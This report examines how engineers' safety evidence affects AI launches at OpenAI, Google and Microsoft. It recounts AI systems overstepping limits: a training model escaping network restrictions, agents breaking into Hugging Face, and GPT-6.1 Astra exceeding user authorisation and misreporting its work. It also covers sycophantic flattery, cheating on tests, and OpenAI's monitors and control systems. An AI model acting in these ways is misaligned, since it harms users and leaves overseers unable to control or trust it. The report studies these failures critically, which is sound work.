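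Most of this requires engineers to produce more evidence. For each model the document covers, OpenAI must write a model report and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, including which foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer true. Engineers can report possible incidents, but the list of people who may propose changes to the document includes the SAG and senior executives but not ordinary staff. One passage strengthens the testers' position. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. An inconclusive test can therefore hold a model back, as it could at Anthropic before the February rewrite.

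In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. By August 18, the company had moved some Astra work into more secure environments and kept many other workloads on hold.

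On the same day, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that parts of the framework date from 2023. It is unclear whether OpenAI has finished the rewrite, so the April 2025 text is still the best guide to who decides.

The August changes gave engineers on duty one new power, which is to pause a model's training or testing without having to prove that the model is dangerous or persuade an executive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors models during training and testing, and alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The company expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can show within thirty minutes that the alarm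 is false.

On September 20, a model in training that OpenAI meant to keep offline exploited a flaw in the network settings and reached a public chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged the breach within fifteen minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert. That is much longer than thirty minutes, but the rule covers only the most serious alerts, and this one may have been rated lower.

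OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until October 1. It also built Control Room, a system that can stop a model anywhere in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any task in which a model acts as an agent, taking actions rather than only answering questions, must now have an approved safety case. If Control Room fails, the most advanced research models cannot produce output until it recovers.

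Safety cases give engineers more to write, and the engineers who review them can withhold approval. A research engineer cannot start a large training run until someone has approved the safety case for it. How much this helps a dissenting engineer depends on who approves the case. If the approver is the manager whose project needs the run, the requirement mostly adds paperwork, but an independent reviewer could use it to stop the project.

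OpenAI described the wider procedure on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now moves from research in sealed environments to use by staff and then to release outside the company, with a safety review before each move. The review before staff use fills much of the gap that the Future of Life Institute had criticised. That review matters because employees can then give a model access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems, according to IT之家's summary of the post, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

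The extra review lets engineers raise a problem earlier, when it is easier to fix and no launch date is at stake. It does not clearly change whose view prevails in a disagreement. OpenAI says its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board's committee, so it is free not to involve them. Under the April 2025 text, the SAG reviews every deployment that the framework covers.

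Staff can also raise concerns with outside assessors. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test AI models or study how they work. Each gets some of the code, data and access to researchers that OpenAI's own teams have. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so its report may still contain some sign of an engineer's warning when it cannot include the details.

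### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day.

The model had two main faults. It tended to exceed what the user had authorised, carrying on without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when this was unsafe. It also reported what it had done less reliably than its predecessor. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

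Along with these faults, GPT-6.1 Astra showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency of earlier models to give up when a task became difficult. If a user asks a model to repair a program but has not supplied a password the repair needs, a lazy model stops too soon, while an overly persistent one goes looking for the password. Jain described the balance between persistence and unauthorised behaviour as a trade-off, so removing one fault could easily bring back the other.

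The Preparedness Framework sets no capability threshold for either fault. It deals with deception and disobedience mainly in the Safeguards Report, which must cover the risk of misalignment once a model reaches High or Critical capability. GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, so its successor probably needed such a report. But in the statements the press quoted, Jain spoke only of a "bar" for safety and alignment and gave no scores, so outsiders do not know who set the bar, whether they set it before the tests, or how far below it the model fell.

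It is also unclear who raised the concerns. Beaumont reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI's researchers had voiced them, while Mint reported that the safety team found the problems. Both accounts could be true, since the researchers may have voiced their concerns by reporting poor results. But neither shows that anyone had to argue against executives who wanted to launch. Because the people who raised the concerns are unnamed, outsiders cannot tell how the company treated them.

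The AP article does not name the person who made the decision. Under the April 2025 rules, that would have been the chief executive or someone he designated. Jain explained the decision, but her title alone does not give her the power to make it. The coverage also does not report whether the SAG made a recommendation or whether the board's committee took part.

Little of the public story appears to depend on anonymous insiders. OpenAI confirmed that it was not releasing the model, and Jain spoke on the record about the trade-off and the two faults. The October date and some descriptions of the model's behaviour come from the Journal's report, and the outlets that repeat them attribute them to OpenAI or its safety team without naming anyone. Those details are plausible and consistent with what Jain said, but they are less well sourced than her own statements. The AI agent that escaped its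 network restrictions on September 20 was a different model, although the two stories broke within days of each other and are easy to confuse.

The AP reported that OpenAI had delayed the model, while other outlets wrote that it had scrapped the release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what had made the model worse and to keep refining the underlying system, which may contribute to later versions of GPT-6. In its November post, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI may never release this version, but it seems to have continued the work.

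### Would the tests have stopped it in a quieter month?

OpenAI was under unusual pressure when it made the decision, and it had a lot to lose from launching a model that its own tests had found to be deceptive. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it had since disclosed several other incidents. Altman had endorsed calls to slow development. The announcement came one day before OpenAI's developer conference and before a meeting between AI executives and President Trump.

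Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also carried less commercial risk than delaying a flagship model, which could have left OpenAI with nothing to sell against a rival's. GPT-6.1 Astra was an upgrade, so delaying it would disappoint some customers, but they already had GPT-6 Astra. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had also added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before.

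OpenAI had earlier released GPT-6 Astra despite a similar fault. Before that release, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model in simulated hacking exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, it completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway.

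The comparison is imperfect, because the institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and the model may have detected that it was in a simulation. OpenAI may also have had good evidence that the safeguards dealt with the problem. Scrutiny was already high by then, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company had told the White House it planned to delay the release. Public attention may have made OpenAI more careful, but the company did not treat every worrying result as a reason to block a launch.

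OpenAI's record is less encouraging from periods when it faced less public attention. It released one version of GPT-4o despite a compressed test and another despite testers' doubts. Such comparisons may mislead, though, because outsiders are much more likely to hear about a launch that went badly than about a model that a company dropped. OpenAI may have shelved other models on engineers' evidence without the public learning of it.

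The September decision shows that bad results can stop a release at OpenAI, including results about behaviour that no capability threshold covers, but it gives little reason to think they would stop one that leadership was determined to launch. Better evidence would be a published case in which the SAG advised against an important release in an ordinary month and leadership followed the advice despite the downsides.

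### A threshold that one company cannot lower

OpenAI proposed a partial answer to the problem of competition in a November 30 post by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. *People must remain in control of the future* argues for safety standards shared by developers and for limits on how far AI may surpass people, though those limits could change over time. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first check would concern monitorability, meaning how reliably people and software can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions.

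The post cites the pause in September, which OpenAI says came "at a real competitive cost". The company made that decision without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Shared rules would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, which would also reduce the need for a clause that relaxes safeguards when a rival has none. They could also help an engineer who wants to delay a launch, because the company's leaders could not lower the standard on their own.

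To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI favours perplexity, used with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a test passage, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4, the same as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Now suppose another company's software splits the same passage into eight tokens, and its model gives the whole passage the same probability, 1/256. Its perplexity is 256^(1/8) = 2, so the second model looks much better even though both predict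 the passage equally well.

Companies could correct for this by using the same text and measuring per character. Other problems are harder to fix. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its scores over time, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

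Eastern Eye describes GPT-6 Astra as the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI changed the model's behaviour mainly through later training, the two versions could have similar perplexity, and GPT-6.1 Astra might never reach a threshold that triggered a shared check. Finding its faults would then still depend on OpenAI's own tests of whether it obeyed limits and reported its work honestly.

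## Two GPT-4o releases: a compressed test and an overruled one

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over behavioural faults that no capability threshold covered. The company's testers had much less influence over two earlier releases, both versions of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT until August 2025. In May 2024 they had about a week to check the original GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before a launch date that leaders had already set. In April 2025 specialists thought an update felt wrong, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial had liked it.

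### One week in May 2024

GPT-4o was the first major model that OpenAI tested under its new Preparedness Framework. In a July 2024 article reprinted by the Sun Journal, the Washington Post reported that some safety team members felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date. Its sources were three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Employees complained, but the testers still had to finish in one week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three sources said, "We basically failed at the process," and complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe.

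Staff expected GPT-4o to pass. What dismayed many of them was that the company had treated the tests as an afterthought.

A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave a more favourable account. He said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team's conclusion afterwards was "Let's not do it again." The team had anticipated the problem. In April he and the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch the team began dry runs. It booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

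OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She also said it would allow more time in future.

*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cites a source who said that testing lasted nine days and that people worked more than twenty hours a day. It also reports that safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches at their request, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she told the safety staff the date could not move. Google was due to open its developer conference on May 14, and OpenAI had scheduled its own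 event for the day before. OpenAI denies that a rival set its timetable and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

Whether the testers finished matters more than whether they had seven days or nine. According to Kahn and colleagues, the testing was not fully complete or verified by the launch, although the team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. This may not contradict the preparedness team member's account, because a team can run every test in a week and still not have time to check the graders, repeat odd results or read what the model wrote.

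Something similar may have happened with the score for persuasion, which measures how well the model could change people's views or get them to act. After the launch, a safety researcher told colleagues that GPT-4o might present a "high" risk in this category. OpenAI had rated it "medium" and had promised not to release a model that was "high" in any category. The company says the later, higher ratings came from a flaw in the method, which could well be right. It also says that hundreds of millions of people have since used the model safely, but this is weak evidence, because that figure would include anyone who used the model to spread a conspiracy theory. In either case, OpenAI was still arguing about the result after it had released the model to the public.

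The fallback plan is the best argument in OpenAI's favour. A bad test result normally threatens the launch, which gives everyone involved a reason to play it down. With a tested substitute ready, OpenAI could have acted on the warning and still kept its launch date and party. But the plan depended on testers finding the problem within the week, and neither article mentions a plan for unclear results.

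### How an update learned to flatter

Less than a year later, the same model had a problem that more testing time might not have solved. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published a week after the release, describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Engineers train an existing model further. They test many small changes separately, then combine the promising ones. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

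The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Sycophancy here includes flattery, validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

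An invented example shows how a small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.69, if feedback has a weight of 30%, but the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, if that weight rises to 40%. Training then pushes the model towards flattery in choices like this, although nobody intended it.

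### What the tests showed and what the testers felt

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which The New York Times interviewed more than forty current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing how the users responded. Staff called the winner HH. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it each day. The return rate had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

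The company's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions and no users, also generally looked good, including those for behaviour. But none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (confidently making things up) and deception mainly to track progress. Researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

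Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, prohibited flattering users or always agreeing with them. Sycophancy could also be measured, because Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

The remaining check was what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model before launch. This was the job of the Model Behavior team, roughly fourteen researchers responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told the Times that the team thought HH felt off. It pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

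OpenAI's account of this warning is milder. The company says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers said the model "felt" slightly off and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk for a while, so both accounts could be accurate if the team used the word in the channel but not in its formal comments on HH. Still, over-the-top validation is a fairly exact description of sycophancy. If the team member remembers correctly, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's post-mortem suggests, and it concerned something the company's own rules prohibited.

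OpenAI wrote that it then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched it because of positive signals from users. Turley oversaw the update, but neither account names the person who made the final decision.

### A quick withdrawal to an imperfect version

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained about its absurd praise. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

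The rollback was fast, and OpenAI openly called the launch "the wrong call". But the previous version, known as GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A milder form of the problem therefore stayed in the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

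The Times found nearly fifty cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The Times did not attribute these cases to HH, which was available for only a few days, but the cases show that flattery can badly harm some users and that withdrawing one update did not remove the danger.

### A deadline and a metric

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision to release HH. Experts often dislike a change of tone, and a company that held back every update someone found slightly off would release very few. The people who had tried HH preferred it, and it may seem presumptuous for a dozen or so specialists to overrule them on a matter of taste. OpenAI could also reverse the decision within days, as it did. An engineer asked to justify a delay would have had no figure to weigh against the A/B test results.

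The A/B test could not detect this fault because training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the test then measured whether users were pleased. A better model and a flattering one would both have scored well, so the good result gave OpenAI little reason to dismiss its testers' concerns. Only the testers had evidence that concerned the behaviour in question and did not depend on whether users enjoyed the conversation. OpenAI later wrote that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measurements.

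In 2024 the testers had tests and a pass mark but too little time to use them well, so a later launch date would have helped. In 2025 a delay would probably have made little difference unless someone had used the time to build a test for sycophancy. The testers had already noticed the problem, but they could report it only as an opinion.

Commercial pressure also affected the two releases differently. In 2024 it came from a deadline, which safety staff could ask a named executive to move. She refused, though she had agreed before. In 2025 the company was already counting user approval and return visits as signs of a better model, so no manager needed to pressure anyone. This seems harder for an engineer to resist, because asking for another week is a familiar request, while telling colleagues to ignore a chart of happier users sounds like refusing to accept evidence.

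### Did testers get more time?

OpenAI promised in July 2024 to allow more time for testing. Its next major model, o1, came out that September, and Kahn and colleagues report that the launch caused similar arguments. Many of the teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, and some staff thought it was not safe enough. A source told the reporters that Altman wanted a quick release largely to impress potential investors, and that the company overruled the objections. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone of the board's safety committee defended the release, saying that OpenAI had evaluated the model rigorously and delivered it safely.

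In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time again. The newspaper's eight sources included staff and outside testers. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, wrote that testing had gone from months to days. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* adds that testers had up to six months with GPT-4 and found dangerous capabilities only after two months. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers now had less than a week. One tester argued that the company should become more cautious as its models became more powerful.

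OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests and so needed less time. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a good reason to spend less time on question sets, which software can run and mark in hours, but a weaker reason to shorten laboratory studies or the work of experts who need time to work out what to ask. The discovery two months into the testing of GPT-4 suggests that people need time to find some dangers, even with automated tests.

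The Financial Times report appeared shortly before OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. METR wrote that it had tested them "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*. METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, so the short test may have made the models look safer than they were. It did not mean that it had less time than for o1, according to a correction reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

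None of this shows that OpenAI reached the wrong conclusion about o3. OpenAI reported in the models' system card that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and found both models below the High threshold in every category the framework tracks, although the group could review only what testers had found.

Outside evaluators have since gained better access. In its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR (2025) used AI to review the model's reasoning. This exposed many cases of cheating on tests and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether METR's measurements could be misleading. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. Access to the final version addresses one complaint from 2025, when OpenAI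 defended testing "near final" models. METR still worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

Better access makes each day of testing more useful, but it does not guarantee more testing time. The clearest sign that OpenAI will now accept delay is that in August 2026 it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's agents had by then broken into Hugging Face, and the company was under much greater public scrutiny than in 2024.

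### Did testers' judgement gain weight?

OpenAI made more specific promises after the sycophancy episode. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch and would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or qualitative judgement, even when an A/B test looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. Willison (2025), a software engineer, had found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

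These promises address what went wrong, but OpenAI did not say who would enforce them, which tester could block a launch, or whether an executive who overruled a tester would have to explain why. Earlier in April 2025, the company had also loosened its Preparedness Framework by removing persuasion, the subject of the dispute over the original GPT-4o, from the risks it covers. The old persuasion tests might not have caught the flattery in HH, but they did concern a model's influence on people. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose), though he was pleased overall that it had updated the framework.

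In August 2025, months after the Model Behavior team had raised the concern, OpenAI merged it into the larger Post Training team, and its founding leader, Joanne Jang, moved to a new research project, according to TechBriefly (2025). The merger may not have been a response to the dispute. It brought testers closer to the people who build the models, as did the later division of the preparedness team's work, but the Model Behavior testers now report to the leader of the team whose models they judge. A later job advertisement, OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, describes a Personality and Model Behavior team that still does this research and also works on models tailored to each user.

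GPT-5, released the same month, flattered users less. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the campaign group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns over a long conversation. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

The pressure to please users soon returned. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that Altman then called for "better use of user signals". The blog post *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on such signals had not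 become much better at science or reasoning, though the signals had made the model more popular.

Using them again did not break OpenAI's promise, which covered what could stop a launch, not how the company trained its models. But it made the promise more important. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, citing low use. People briefed on the decision told The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, that the company had also struggled to contain the model's potential for harm.

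The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that the promise has some effect, since the model had the kind of faults OpenAI had said would block a launch. But OpenAI said the model missed a "bar", which suggests that testers had measurements to cite, and the Model Behavior team had none in April 2025. OpenAI has yet to describe a case in which it cancelled a launch because its own staff thought something was wrong, even though users liked the model and the tests looked good.

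## Google, Microsoft and Meta: engineers in product risk review

Google, Microsoft and Meta often release AI as part of an existing product, such as a search engine or a social network. Before a launch, specialists may carry out a product risk review, looking for ways the product could mislead users, invade their privacy or harm children. Engineers build the product, try it out, answer the reviewers' questions and sometimes report problems that the review missed. Whether these findings can delay a launch depends on how much power the company gives its reviewers and whether it has to consult them.

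### Google: the review of Bard

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told the executives on an internal technology review council to fast-track AI projects. Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting and later described it to her staff. She recalled that some executives had said they would maintain safety standards.

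Google scored its products in several categories to measure their readiness for release. According to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Gennai told her group in December that products still had to score 100% for child safety. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. She suggested the lower score so that Google could release products faster, and the article mentions no new evidence about how much bias was acceptable.

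Google also asked employees to try Bard, its new chatbot, before its public release. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third found that its scuba diving advice was likely to cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

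In March two reviewers from Gennai's group submitted a formal risk evaluation that recommended blocking the launch. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg reported that she overruled the evaluation but did not describe any changes to the document.

Gennai gives a different account. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to give a view on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added more risks. She told Business Insider that she had sent the expanded analysis to a committee of senior product, research and business leaders, who decided on a limited experimental launch. She told Bloomberg that the committee's approval came with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

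These accounts are partly compatible, since a document can list more risks than before and still describe each one as less serious. The missing recommendation matters more. Gennai's view that reviewers should describe the risks and leave the decision to others resembles the division of roles at Anthropic and OpenAI. But decision-makers also learn from a recommendation how serious the people who studied the product think its risks are. Neither news organisation reports whether the committee knew that two reviewers wanted to block the launch. If it did not, Gennai's edit withheld important information from the committee.

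Google opened Bard to some users on March 21 and called it an experiment. The company said it limited the release because of the internal debates, so the objections may have had some effect. It later told Business Insider that users widely recognised how cautious the release had been. Some employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. People still dispute whether Google hurried. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* reports, with open disbelief, that Google vice president Elizabeth Reid denied at an antitrust trial that the company had rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. The December "code red" and Walker's instruction strongly suggest that competition affected the timing.

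The two reviewers remain anonymous, and the reports do not cover what happened to them. Safety and ethics staff told Bloomberg that the company had instructed them not to get in the way of generative AI products. One former employee said that asking to work on fairness had hurt their performance review. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams.

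Two employees also said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions included Google Cloud's own review process and research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics or children. Voluntary review weakens reviewers even when nobody edits their work, because a product team that expects an unwelcome answer can skip the review.

### Microsoft: an engineer tests Copilot Designer

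Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, about six weeks before Google released Bard. The Times reports that ethicists and other Microsoft employees had raised similar concerns the year before, and that five current and former employees said the company did not consistently enforce its responsible AI guidelines. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the remaining members of its Ethics and Society team. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

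Later that year, an engineer outside the review process found problems in another product, Copilot Designer, which makes images from written prompts using OpenAI's DALL·E 3 model. The engineer, Shane Jones, was a principal software engineering lead who worked on AI products for Microsoft's retail customers, according to The Durango Herald. He had no part in developing Copilot Designer and red-teamed it in his spare time.

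On December 1, 2023, Jones told his managers that he had found a way around some of DALL·E 3's guardrails. They asked him to report it through Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. In a reply the same day, which Jones gave to GeekWire, Microsoft said the problem did not seem to affect its network or user accounts, suggested that he contact OpenAI, and closed the case. Jones submitted the details through OpenAI's website on December 9 and received no response.

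On December 14 he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3, and told Microsoft about it. His manager soon told him that the legal department wanted him to delete it at once and would explain why by email. He deleted it. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, Jones (2024) writes that the legal department refused to communicate with him directly. He also did not know whether Microsoft had passed his LinkedIn letter to OpenAI's board, where Microsoft had an observer.

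He then wrote to three members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general on January 30, 2024, shortly after fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread online. He later met staff of the Senate's commerce committee. In February he tried Microsoft again, asking the company to withdraw Copilot Designer temporarily in a post on an internal forum for reaching senior leaders. The post received more than 70,000 views.

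On March 6 Jones wrote to the board committee and to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He told her that Microsoft had refused to withdraw the product. It had also not adopted his more modest suggestions to add warnings and change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

### Microsoft's answer and its changes

Microsoft said in January that it had investigated Jones's report and that his techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image products. OpenAI gave a similar answer about its own systems. Microsoft also said that a senior product leader had shared his feedback with OpenAI, and that he should have used its internal channels before going public. Jones replied that he had, and produced the message closing his case. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien,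 2024) reports that after the March letters, Microsoft thanked him for his testing and again pointed to its internal channels.

The January denials dealt with the bypass Jones had reported in December. By March his main complaint was that Copilot Designer produced harmful images even when nobody was trying to get round its filters. The prompt "car accident" had produced an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. So even if Microsoft was right that the bypass did not work on its products, Jones could still be right that Copilot Designer was unsuitable for children. In *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, Tom's Hardware supports his wider complaint with its own test results.

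Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT's safeguards already prevented many of these problems, although ChatGPT used the same image model. If so, Microsoft could have reduced the harm with better filters of its own, and sending Jones to OpenAI addressed only part of the problem.

Microsoft changed the product within days of the March letters. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), citing CNBC, reports that the tool blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (a reference to cannabis). It also refused to show children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, and it warned users that repeated violations could get them suspended. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company continually monitored and adjusted its filters. Jones had already complained internally for three months, which suggests but does not prove that publicity helped.

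The new blocks were narrow. CNBC could still produce bloody crash scenes, and the prompt "automobile accident" produced images of women in lacy clothing on top of damaged cars. When Windows Central tried the same prompt, the tool blocked it, but it made an image when the request was a full sentence. Blocking the phrases in a complaint is quick, but it doesn't change the model's tendency to produce such images. To check whether a fix works more generally, engineers need to test many harmless prompts the complaint did not mention.

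Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer. AIWI's *Shane Jones* reports that Jones kept his job and that OpenAI later met him to discuss his concerns and publicly thanked him for finding another fault. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter, but AIWI found no public record of whether the agency or Microsoft's board acted on his requests.

### What his position allowed

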